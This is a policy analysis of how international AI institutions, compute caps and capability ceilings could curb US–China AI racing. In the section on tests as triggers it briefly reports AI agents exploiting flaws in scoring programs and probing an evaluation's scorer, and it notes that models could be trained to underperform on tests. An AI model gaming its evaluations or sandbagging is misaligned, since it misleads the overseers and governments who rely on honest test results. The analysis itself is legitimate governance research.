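The main counterpart to the Safety Project is a network of national AI safety institutes, which nine countries and the European Union launched in 2024 to work on common methods for testing advanced AI. The founding members included the United States but not China, which has since created its own counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association began operating in early 2025. The network lets institutes compare tests and run joint exercises, but it does not pool researchers and compute on anything like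 CERN's scale. It also cannot make a company slow down when a test goes badly.

An incremental version of the Safety Project could begin with both governments running the same few tests on their own systems and exchanging the results. Each side would learn whether the other took the same dangers seriously, which matters in an assurance game. But the tests would not stop either state from advancing once its systems passed.

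### Access as a reward for restraint

Ho and colleagues describe two "more speculative" ways in which the Frontier AI Collaborative could reduce rivalry. The first is to reward states that accept stricter rules, which might include limits on military AI, with access to its AI. This could work well with countries that have no frontier AI of their own. Kenya or Brazil, for example, would give up little and gain a lot by agreeing not to build a dangerous system in exchange for the use of an excellent one.

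The United States and China already have frontier AI. The United States would get nothing from access to a system that was behind its own. China might gain more, but only as long as the shared system was better than what its developers could soon build themselves. If China trails by eight months, access to today's best American model is worth roughly an eight-month head start. The more Chinese developers can already learn from American systems without permission, the less that access is worth. Access to chips would be a better reward, since a chip factory is harder to copy than a model. But the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to chips again in November 2026.

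An agreement could still give each side something different. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a deal in which the leader shares some of its older discoveries and the follower stops its own research. The idea comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear technology.

In the model, research can lead to useful discoveries, accidents that harm both states, or a breakthrough called transformative AI. Neither state knows how many discoveries it needs for the breakthrough. Under the deal, whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one with the follower, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The follower gives up its chance of reaching transformative AI first, but it gets new technology without paying for research, and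 both states suffer fewer accidents.

Sharing knowledge can persuade the follower to stay out of the race when money would not. If the follower took money to stay out, it would fall further behind and eventually lose its ability to restart the race, and the leader would then have no reason to keep paying. The follower would foresee this and refuse. A follower that receives technology stays close enough to the leader that its threat to restart the race is credible.

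Whether both states accept the deal depends on the size of the gap between them. In one example, being first to transformative AI brings a benefit of 1 in every later period, and being second brings a loss of 4. If the follower is one discovery behind, it would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather race because it has little to fear. Both accept the deal only when the gap is two discoveries. Stafford and Trager find that the range of gaps at which both accept can be wider with other numbers, and that a deal can sometimes survive when neither state can observe the other perfectly.

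The main difficulty for the United States and China is that American developers would continue toward transformative AI while Chinese developers stopped, so the restraint would not be mutual. The arrangement would also give China technology that the United States considered safe to share but leave it in permanent second place, which Salib expects China to reject.

The deal could still be part of a more balanced agreement. If both sides accepted a ceiling, the United States might share older systems in return for inspections of Chinese data centers while China caught up. China would lose less by waiting, and the United States would get evidence it could not obtain otherwise. But the two governments would have to negotiate the ceiling separately, since access alone would not make the United States stop.

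### Would sharing speed up the follower?

Sharing any technology that China could not have built as quickly alone would shorten the American lead. Supporters of that lead would see this as a drawback even if the Collaborative shared only older systems, since developers can learn from an older system how to build a better one. American companies might speed up to restore their advantage, so the reward for restraint could accelerate development on both sides.

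On the other hand, a follower that catches up may take fewer risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a large gap can be more dangerous than a close race if the two sides are bitter enemies and the follower is quite capable. Such a follower has little hope of winning if it is careful, but it might win by using its technology before it fully understands the dangers. If it caught up, it could use an equally powerful version more safely. If there is less enmity or the follower is weaker, it holds back while it is behind and becomes more dangerous as it catches up.

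Chinese developers are capable and only months behind, so the dangerous case is plausible if relations are bad enough. This weakens the argument that an American lead is always safer, and is consistent with the laboratory finding that people who are behind tend to take more risks. But officials cannot use the model to determine how many months of lead are safest, and its creators caution against using it as a general argument for widening or narrowing the gap. They think it may be better to reduce enmity or persuade both sides not to deploy a particularly risky technology.

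### A neutral coalition

The second speculative idea is for the Collaborative to become a technologically powerful coalition that belongs to neither side. Ho and colleagues suggest that it could reduce the consequences of falling behind and limit the winner's power. If either country reached a dangerous capability first, the other could rely on the coalition for protection.

In the earlier example with p = 0.5, a state that restrains itself alone gets 5, so it needs to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back. If help from the coalition raised that payoff to 20, the state would need to be only one-third sure. At p = 0.2, however, the same help would not remove the temptation to cheat, because advancing alone would still be worth 80 and joint restraint only 60. The coalition would also have to reduce the payoff from advancing alone to below 60, for example by making everyone's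 computer networks so secure that a lead brought little military advantage.

A coalition without the United States and China would struggle to do this. According to the UN panel's report, quoted by The Indian Express, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. Other countries produced 13 of that year's 107 notable AI models. The Collaborative could buy or license systems from the two leading countries, but Washington or Beijing could then cut off access in a crisis, when its members would need them.

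The Collaborative might not need a frontier system if it concentrated on defense. The 2023 paper mentions repairing weaknesses in critical infrastructure, countering disinformation and studying likely threats in advance. These uses would help even if the Collaborative's systems never reached the frontier. But a system that repairs weaknesses could also help an attacker, so the Collaborative would need to protect it from theft and restrict who could use it. If the Collaborative built a system that rivaled the best American and Chinese ones, both countries might treat it as a third competitor.

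Some benefits of winning, such as prestige, would be difficult to share. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses Joslyn Barnhart's study of the US–Soviet space race, which emphasizes prestige. A state that receives excellent technology from a coalition may still want to be seen as having built the best system itself.

A proposal published in Lawfare would have the United States and China create a joint AI lab and make it the best in the world. Its premise is that a promise to share frontier models is not credible, because either country could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one. As long as the joint lab stayed ahead, both countries would have access to the frontier, and neither could gain a decisive advantage by having the best AI.

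A joint lab would address each government's fear of falling behind more directly than a coalition of other countries would. But the two governments would still need to verify that no secret project had overtaken the lab. And unless they also limited its work, the lab would use their combined resources to advance AI capabilities as quickly as possible. They might stop racing each other and still increase the danger of losing control of AI.

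### Benefit sharing in 2026

Both countries support sharing the benefits of AI, at least in principle. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese-led resolution on building AI capacity in poorer countries. In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would soon propose ways to help countries manage AI "and share in its rewards" (United Nations (2026)). These efforts mostly address the problem that Ho and colleagues put first, that many countries cannot afford advanced AI or lack the skills and infrastructure to use it.

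The largest national efforts to spread AI also serve the rivalry. In July 2025, President Trump ordered a program to export complete packages of American AI technology, including chips, models and applications. That month, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and presented it as a way to help developing countries catch up. Such programs can spread useful technology, but they also give each country a reason to attract customers and allies before the other does.

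Neither program offers the other leading country access in exchange for restraint. A Collaborative independent of both could do more for poorer countries, and it might persuade some of them not to build dangerous systems of their own. That would help the United States and China keep a limit they had already accepted, because each would have less reason to fear that a third country was catching up.

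## What a standards and monitoring organization can do about racing

Of the four institutions, the Advanced AI Governance Organization could do the most about racing. It would write rules for frontier developers and might monitor their compliance. Monitoring compliance is one of only two functions with an unqualified "Yes" for geopolitical risk in the 2023 table.

What the organization can do about racing depends on whether it sets safety standards, monitors compliance with an existing rule, or negotiates a limit on the leading states. It would be setting a standard if it required developers to test each new model for its ability to attack computer networks. It would be monitoring compliance if it sent inspectors to American and Chinese companies to see whether they ran the tests. Neither job would settle how much compute each country could use for its largest training run. Washington and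 Beijing would have to agree on that figure, and someone would have to bring them together to negotiate it.

Ho and colleagues propose that the organization set standards and, more tentatively, that it monitor compliance. They expect common standards to save national regulators some work, put pressure on states that ignore them and make later international frameworks easier to agree on. They would add monitoring where states have "incentives to undercut each other's regulatory commitments", a description that fits racing. But states can undercut commitments only after making them, and Ho and colleagues leave it to others to negotiate any limit on the leaders.

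### What common standards could achieve

Racing includes taking less care because of a rival, and standards could reduce that even without a limit. Rendall and colleagues warn that trying to reach AGI first risks "a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation". A minimum standard that both countries obeyed would keep their safety practices from falling below a set level.

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* gives an idea of how much a floor might help. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader's care can be no higher than 0.2, because otherwise the follower could overtake it by taking even less care. Suppose we add a rule, which the original model lacks, that neither team's care may fall below 0.6. The leader can then raise its care to 0.8, above the required minimum, because the follower could overtake it only by breaking the rule. This cuts the chance of disaster from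 80% to 20%. If the follower can break the rule in secret, however, the leader is back at 0.2, so the benefit depends on both the standard and the monitoring.

Developers that met a well-monitored standard could still improve their systems as fast as they were able, but the standard could make both countries more careful. The claim that the four institutions would have no effect on racing is therefore too strong.

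The standard would also have to cover the right projects. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that national rules sometimes exempt national security work. For instance, a country may ban research on biological weapons but allow its own government to do some to develop countermeasures. A similar exemption for AI would exclude the military projects that a rival fears most from the standard.

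### From self-reporting to inspections

The least intrusive monitoring that Ho and colleagues describe is self-reporting, which states already do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. For AI, states might register large training runs. A rival would learn only what a government chose to declare. But if American intelligence found a large Chinese training run that was missing from the register, it would have evidence of a clear breach instead of merely suspicious activity.

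ICAO, FATF and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which regulates shipping, also check whether governments have adopted the recommended rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. A similar AI organization might examine whether Chinese law required safety tests and whether regulators punished companies that skipped them. It would be much less likely to find a project that the government wanted to hide, because it would depend on that government for most of its information.

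The most intrusive option is to detect large data centers and inspect them, somewhat as the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities. If the technical problems could be solved, inspections would provide much better evidence of compliance with a cap on training compute than a register or a review of laws would. But Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive, and a limit on the United States and China would need the kind of monitoring that rivals are least willing to accept.

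In a footnote, they warn that it will be "highly difficult to implement adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides". They are more hopeful about monitoring smaller-scale competition, and they think major powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. So the "Yes" in the table means that monitoring would help manage rivalry between states if they accepted it, not that the United States and China will accept it.

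In the "more distant case" of agreements like arms control treaties, Ho and colleagues expect some states to stay out because they fear that others will cheat secretly or that inspectors will pass state secrets to an adversary. Rules on handling information could ease the fear of leaked secrets, and automated monitoring might allow closer inspection of large training runs without revealing their contents. Large projects should also be easier to track because they need so much compute. But Ho and colleagues doubt that states could rely on their own satellites and other remote instruments, so the parties would have to negotiate how to check on each other. Such negotiations were difficult for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed for the Biological Weapons Convention.

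### Aviation, money laundering and nuclear safeguards

The three main precedents for the Governance Organization all get states to follow common rules, but they differ in what a state loses by refusing and in how they treat the most powerful states.

| Organization | What it checks | What a state risks by failing | Position of the leading powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Whether states enforce aviation safety rules | Its airlines' access to foreign airspace | Same rules, for civil aircraft only |
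| FATF | Whether states act against money laundering | Easy dealings with foreign banks | Same standards, but hard to punish |
| IAEA | Whether states divert nuclear material to weapons | Sanctions and the loss of civilian nuclear help | May keep their arsenals |

ICAO's rules are effective because countries can close their airspace to those that break them. The United States, for example, bars foreign airlines that fall short of its safety standards. An airline that can't land abroad loses much of its business, but an AI developer can train and use a system in its own country. If other countries banned an American model, its developer would lose foreign customers, though the US government could still use it. The treaty behind ICAO, the Chicago Convention of 1944, also excludes military aircraft, so it has made civil aviation safer without limiting any country's air force.

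FATF has similar leverage over countries that need foreign banks, because those banks grow wary of customers from places with weak controls. This leverage is weaker against the United States. In 2016, FATF's evaluators gave the United States their lowest rating for its rules on identifying who really owns a company. Foreign banks kept dealing in dollars because stopping would have hurt them more than it hurt the United States.

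The IAEA's inspections mainly check that states without nuclear weapons are not making them. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that this model applies largely to regional powers and that great powers have not submitted to anything as invasive. Under Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the parties promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race, but the treaty gives the IAEA no part in those negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their arsenals through separate agreements with each other.

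An AI organization modeled on the IAEA could still support a US–China limit by monitoring other countries. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty supported the later cuts in deployed warheads, because the United States and Russia might have wanted more warheads if they had faced more nuclear-armed states. Inspectors who assured Washington and Beijing that no third country was building a dangerous system would remove one reason to abandon a limit. They could do this without entering American or Chinese data centers, but the two governments would first have to agree on the limit themselves.

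### What leverage would work on the United States or China?

Ho and colleagues suggest rewards and penalties to get states to take part. Members could gain access to AI technology or computing resources, and they might refuse to import AI from countries the organization had not certified. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) develop this idea into a scheme for civilian AI that certifies whole jurisdictions. Certified countries could restrict imports from uncertified ones and refuse to sell them specialized hardware. They might have to adopt these restrictions to keep their own certification, which would discourage them from quietly trading with uncertified countries.

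The penalty needed to deter a state from racing depends on how much it would gain by advancing alone. Suppose a state values joint restraint at 3, advancing alone at 4, a race at 2 and restraining itself alone at 1. A penalty of more than 1 on any state that advances then makes restraint the better choice, whatever the rival does. If advancing alone would bring a decisive lead worth 10, the penalty has to exceed 7. Losing foreign sales might be a large enough penalty in the first case, but seems very unlikely to be in the second.

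Some smaller countries control technology that both the United States and China need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes a large share of those chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory refuse to supply any country that broke a limit, including the United States, but both depend on the United States for their security, and the chip industry relies on American design software. They therefore seem more likely to join an American embargo on China than to impose one on the United States.

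Threatening to withhold chips from China has become less effective because the United States already restricts their export there. Restrictions that apply whether or not China complies give it no reason to comply. Chips are therefore more useful as a reward for complying, but an international organization could offer them only if the United States agreed.

Foreign regulators may have more influence over companies than over governments. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that even countries behind in technology can impose billion-dollar fines on multinationals such as Google. They also think governments might want an outside body to monitor AI companies, since it could reassure other countries more credibly than the companies' own government could. As long as private companies build most frontier AI, the Governance Organization therefore has a chance to monitor and influence them. Emery-Xu and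 colleagues doubt that this chance will last, because they expect governments to take a larger role as the technology becomes more powerful.

A government can also protect its companies by pressuring the organization. In October 2025, members of the IMO were due to vote on a charge for ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States threatened countries that supported the charge with measures including visa restrictions and port fees, and the members postponed the decision for a year. An organization that tried to penalize the United States over AI could expect similar pressure.

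The most valuable thing the United States or China can offer the other is its own restraint, and the most serious threat either can make is to resume racing. The Governance Organization could certify that both sides were complying, and perhaps recommend a response if one was not, but the reward and the penalty would have to come from the two governments.

### What other proposals included

Other proposals covered the function missing from the four models. A 2023 literature review by the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, sorted 47 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models, one of which is the "enforcement of standards or restrictions". The proposals under this model include a UN agency to control AI, a registry of advanced chips, an "Open Skies for AI" and a bilateral regime between the United States and China.

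The review also lists the Advanced AI Governance Organization there, as well as under the coordination of policy and regulation. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that the 2023 paper left out restrictions altogether. An organization that can issue and withdraw certificates has some power to enforce rules, and it could monitor a compute cap if two states gave it that task.

But enforcing a restriction is different from getting rivals to accept it. The review has a separate model for political consensus-building and norm-setting, with common examples including the G7, the G20 and the UN climate conferences, where governments negotiate over emissions. It lists none of the four institutions under that model. The 2023 paper borrowed from the IPCC for its Commission but included no counterpart to the climate conferences.

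The review therefore refutes the broader claim that nobody in 2023 was proposing institutions to restrict AI or to manage relations between the United States and China. The narrower claim about the four models still mostly holds, though one of them could enforce a limit that others had negotiated.

### Non-proliferation or limits on the leaders

Emery-Xu and colleagues raise a different objection, that limits on the leading powers may not be achievable. One of them, Robert Trager, also co-wrote the 2023 paper. The group classifies governance by who enforces it, from professional groups to international bodies, and by whether it applies to a technology's development, spread or use. They find four arrangements that might work for governments' military AI.

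| Arrangement | How it works | Effect on the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation with norms of use ("NPT+") | A few states keep the technology, deny it to others and compensate them | Leaves them free to advance |
| Verifiable limits | States or an international body enforce limits on development | Restricts them |
| International monopoly | One international body controls the most advanced AI | Takes the most advanced work out of their hands |
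| Hegemony | One state gains a lead that others can't close | Restricts only the losers |

Emery-Xu and colleagues find a strong precedent for only one multilateral option, non-proliferation. Powerful states like it because it protects their position. It is also easier to check, since tracking goods that cross a border is less invasive than watching what happens inside a country. They add that a breach matters less, because once several states have nuclear weapons, one more makes little difference.

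Whether non-proliferation would be enough to prevent racing depends on how the danger develops. If developers learn to build safe systems and gain little from going beyond them, the few countries with advanced AI might have no strong reason to race. Similarly, once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and retaliate, another nuclear warhead added little, and they could agree to limit the number they deployed. But if every advance in AI remains worth some risk, non-proliferation would only reduce the number of countries racing, and the United States and China would still be among them.

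Verifiable limits would deal with that danger, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They discuss three apparent exceptions:

- **Biological Weapons Convention.** Biological weapons could harm the side that used them, and nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. The treaty had no provisions for verification, and the Soviet Union violated it.
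- **Outer Space Treaty.** It banned the deployment of nuclear weapons in orbit, not their development, at a time when they had little military use there.
- **Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.** It limited defenses that would not have changed the balance of power. The United States withdrew when they began to look workable.

This is a serious warning, but the record doesn't show that a limit on AI is impossible. States have faced few powerful technologies with no substitute, so the sample is small. The case of biological weapons is also more encouraging than Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest. Governments were more willing to give up a weapon that might harm its owner, and AI that escapes human control would pose the same danger. A less capable system that people could control might then be an adequate substitute. For a limit to work, both governments would have to believe the danger is real, and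 they would need much better verification than the Biological Weapons Convention had.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add that limits could make a race worse by keeping competitors close together. If several were on the verge of a breakthrough, one of them would be more likely to cheat. A leader may also refuse to give up its advantage, so they think limits might be easiest to introduce before anyone has pulled far ahead. They consider it too soon to choose between non-proliferation, verified limits and an international monopoly.

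They are more definite about the role the 2023 paper gives the Governance Organization. They expect international standards to reduce the risks of civilian AI, especially where governments tie market access to compliance, but conclude that such standards "would not stop AI races in the military domain". Their article therefore supports the claim about the four models but casts doubt on whether the missing function could ever be supplied.

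### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's first attempt to create an international AI organization, in 2025, did not win formal approval, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). On July 16, 2026, China and 28 other countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in the city. Eight more countries, among them Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on July 30 and 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives Signing the* (2026). The published accounts of the signings do not name the United States.

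WAICO's founding agreement aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A summary by RCC, a grouping of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. These functions are closest to the standard-setting half of the Governance Organization, and they include some of the Collaborative's work on access. The announced functions do not include inspecting developers or limiting China's own advance.

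WAICO could take on more later. When China first proposed it, a Chinese official said it would start with technical and ethical guidelines and be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. But the Trump administration opposed a UN panel that only assesses research, so it is unlikely to let an organization based in Shanghai set limits on American companies.

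Ho and colleagues foresaw that aligned countries might form clubs, which can decide faster but may find it harder to recruit other countries later. If the United States and its allies set up a rival club, each club could certify its own members' AI. Exclusion would then be a much weaker threat, because a country that failed one club's standards could turn to the other.

WAICO's support for open-source AI could also hinder non-proliferation. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no organization can take them back. If the United States and China ever agreed to keep the most dangerous systems from other countries, China would have to reconcile that agreement with its promise to give WAICO's members wider access to AI.

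## Choosing what to limit and at what level for each side

If the United States and China agreed to restrain AI development, they would have to choose a quantity to limit and a level for each side. The choice of quantity matters because developers who can't get more of one input will look for other ways to make progress. A restraint body, an institution that sets, checks and revises such limits, could limit at least five quantities.

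| Quantity | What the body counts | Link to danger | How it drifts | Cost to ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run | Operations used to train one model | Moderate, since larger runs tend to produce more capable models | Better algorithms get more from each operation | Low at first, higher as the cap falls |
| Total compute | AI chips, or the power supply of data centers | Loose, since the same chips do harmless work | Chips and algorithms both improve | High |
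| Measured capability | Scores on agreed tests | Closest in principle | Users add tools and running time, and tests go out of date | Low if it covers only dangerous abilities |
| AI-run AI research | Work that AI systems do on their successors | Close to the danger of sudden acceleration | The line between assistance and automation blurs | Low |
| Interval between generations | Months between major training runs | Weak, since steps can be any size | Developers take bigger steps or improve models in between | Moderate, since users wait longer |

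### Limits on compute, research and time

Most designs for an agreement start with a cap on compute per training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and the four that name a prohibited level set it between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The main advantage of such a cap is that it can prevent a dangerous model from being built, because a developer has to assemble the chips first. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once the model exists, its owner can't prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy.

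A cap on total compute would cover training, research and the running of finished models, so it would be harder to evade than a narrower cap. It would also do much more economic harm, because the chips that could train a forbidden system also run models for customers, and a tight cap would ration harmless services.

Letting the stock of chips grow during a pause is also dangerous. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario the nonprofit recommends rather than predicts, the United States and China delay superintelligence to 2040 under a deal called Plan A. The deal holds back software from about 2030 while compute keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* works out what would happen if the deal collapsed. Compute would have grown about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence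 explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks after a collapse in 2033 and a day or less after one in 2040.

Forethought leans toward freezing chips first and letting software improve slowly. If that went badly, the two countries could add chips later, but governments would be very reluctant to destroy data centers they had already built. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to keep safe than smaller, opaque ones. Forethought is unsure which route is safer, but its argument is a good reason for a restraint body not to cap only training runs.

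Limiting AI-run AI research would address the acceleration of AI progress more directly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that the first systems that can fully automate AI development might create far more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power. The think tank IFP proposes that governments identify which automated research is likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for it. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff into serving customers or making further automation safer, so ordinary users would lose little and might gain.

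A limit on using AI for AI research is hard to define because the term covers both a programmer who asks an AI system for ten lines of code and a thousand AI agents designing the next model. Developers could easily satisfy a rule against research without human involvement by having someone approve results without reading them. IFP leaves open whether to limit research above a certain speed or research into particular capabilities.

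A cruder rule would let developers use only older models for research. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, simulates this for a leader whose rival is six months behind. The rule lowers the risk of catastrophe from the leader's own program from 75% to 68%. But if the rival keeps racing, the rule raises the global risk from 80% to 87%, because the rival can catch up when both have highly capable systems. These figures describe an illustrative scenario, but they suggest that this kind of limit could increase global risk unless both countries adopt it.

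The two countries could also agree on a minimum interval between model generations. Training a new generation can take months, which already slows AI-run research somewhat, and an interval rule would stop developers from removing that delay. It would also give testers more time with each model. But on its own, the rule would encourage bigger steps between generations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued, extending the interval from one year to two would raise the increase in compute between generations from fivefold to 25-fold.

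### Why a training cap has to fall

Both countries could obey a fixed cap on training compute and still make large advances in AI if algorithms keep improving. Suppose they agree never to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a training run. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run at the cap will produce what would have taken nine times as much compute when the agreement began. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, the multiple will be 36.

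Nobody knows very precisely how fast the compute needed for a given level of AI performance is falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates, including one based on 231 language models, in which that compute halved every 8.4 months. Another is based on the falling price of running openly available models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models with earlier ones that needed more training compute to perform as well, but describes this method as quite unreliable because there is so little data.

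| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | What a fixed cap permits after two years, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 231 language models, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) | 7× (3× to 40×) |
| Prices of running models, in the same paper | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×) | 10× (2× to 46×) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | 4× to 36× |
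| Range given by Barnett | 3× to 60× | 9× to 3,600× |
| Direct comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2× to 400×, median about 10× | 4× to 160,000×, median about 100× |

To keep the cap's effect constant, the restraint body would have to divide the cap each year by that year's gain in efficiency. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall after two years to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ if efficiency tripled annually, or to about 2.8 × 10²³ if it grew sixfold. If the body assumed a threefold gain and the true figure was six, the effective compute of the most capable permitted run would still double every year. A reciprocal slowdown would also need a falling cap. If the two governments let effective compute double annually while efficiency tripled, they would have to cut the cap by a third each year.

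A fixed schedule of cuts could also miss sudden jumps in algorithmic efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A similar change could make a cap far too loose within months.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests lowering the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. For example, if GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a new model matched it on agreed tests with 5 × 10²⁴, the body would cut the cap to a quarter. This rule needs no forecast, but it works only after somebody discloses the improvement, and developers who expected a cut would have a reason to hide it. The body could combine the two methods by lowering the cap a little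 every year and cutting it further when new evidence appeared. If the yearly cut took effect automatically, neither government could loosen the limit by stalling the talks.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how much compute past innovations needed. It concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, because researchers could have developed many of those innovations under a cap. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that efficiency gains depend on scale. An earlier estimate put the gains at 22,000-fold over a decade, but they might have been only about 20-fold for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. A low cap might therefore lose its effect more slowly than a high one, though all the proposed caps are at least 100 million times larger than runs of that size.

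Lowering the cap to keep pace with more efficient algorithms would eventually affect people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. A cap that started at 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to 10²², a training run that a university laboratory can afford, in about six years if efficiency tripled annually and in about four years if it grew sixfold annually. Barnett warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research on algorithms as well. A compute cap would mainly delay progress, and for how long depends on the rate of algorithmic improvement, which nobody has measured well.

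### Tests as triggers

A ceiling on measured capability seems to avoid these problems, because it would apply to what a system can do, however it was built. One obvious candidate is the time horizon measured by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the measure "has its flaws" but considers its trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

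By the spring of 2026, the best models had reached the limit of what METR's tests could measure. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours and cautioned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Two governments could have used those tasks to enforce a ceiling of eight hours, but not one of 40. IFP estimates that these horizons double roughly every seven months, and Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that they double about every four, so making the tasks twice as long would keep the tests useful for only about four to seven more months. Longer tasks are also expensive to calibrate, because testers have to measure how long skilled people take to do them.

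Results can also depend on how testers score cheating. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks, ten of them by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Its score is 60% if testers count those ten as successes, 50% if they count them as failures, and about 56% if they leave them out. With a ceiling of 55%, the scoring rule would determine whether the country had broken the agreement. Counting cheating as failure would also make a model look less capable because it was good at defeating safeguards, an ability the ceiling should probably cover. METR did not consider its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust. After investigating the attack on Hugging Face, METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their evaluation's scorer worked.

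A ceiling would also change developers' incentives in testing. They normally want high scores because these attract customers. If a high score meant they had to stop, they would want low scores, and could get them by testing a model without useful tools or training it to do badly.

Even an honest test may miss what a model can do later. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe three sources of improvement that don't require a better underlying model:

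- **More computation when the model runs.** DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the small units of text that models produce.
- **Better surrounding software.** Google's Big Sleep gave a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and it found a previously unknown software vulnerability.
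- **Restricted assets.** A government could combine a model with classified data or military hardware that the testers never had. The paper cites research in which specialized data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute.

Goemans and colleagues, including Lewis Ho and Allan Dafoe from the 2023 paper, call a model's absolute capability ceiling "an increasingly elusive target". They suggest asking instead what an actor with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. That question is sensible for criminals, whose resources are limited, but much harder to answer for the US or Chinese government, which could spend more on improving a model than any testing institute could.

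Tests also come late, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it. Testing at intervals during training and setting the ceiling well below the dangerous level would leave some room for error. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that because evaluations can miss unknown risks, they are not sufficient as the direct trigger for a pause, but are valuable for adjusting a compute threshold. That seems the better use for them between rivals, because a disputed score would then lead to an argument over next year's cap instead of an immediate accusation of cheating.

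### Equal limits for unequal rivals

Forethought uses figures from Plan A, in which the United States has 80% of the world's AI compute before the deal and China has 8%. For simplicity, we can suppose that the United States starts with 100 units and China with 10.

| Rule | United States | China | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 40 units | 40 | Up to 40 | China, which may quadruple its compute while the United States cuts |
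| Equal cut of 50% | 50 | 5 | The United States, which keeps its tenfold advantage |
| Fixed ratio of 5:3, with the United States at 100 | 100 | Up to 60 | China at first, though it has to stay second |
| Frozen gap of 90 units, with 50 more for each | 150 | 60 | China in relative terms, since the ratio falls from 10:1 to 2.5:1 |

The entries for China are allowances, which it could use only if it had enough chips. If American export controls continued and China's own factories produced little, permission to have 60 units would be worth much less than it appears. Offering China a generous ceiling while withholding the chips would be close to offering a frozen ratio.

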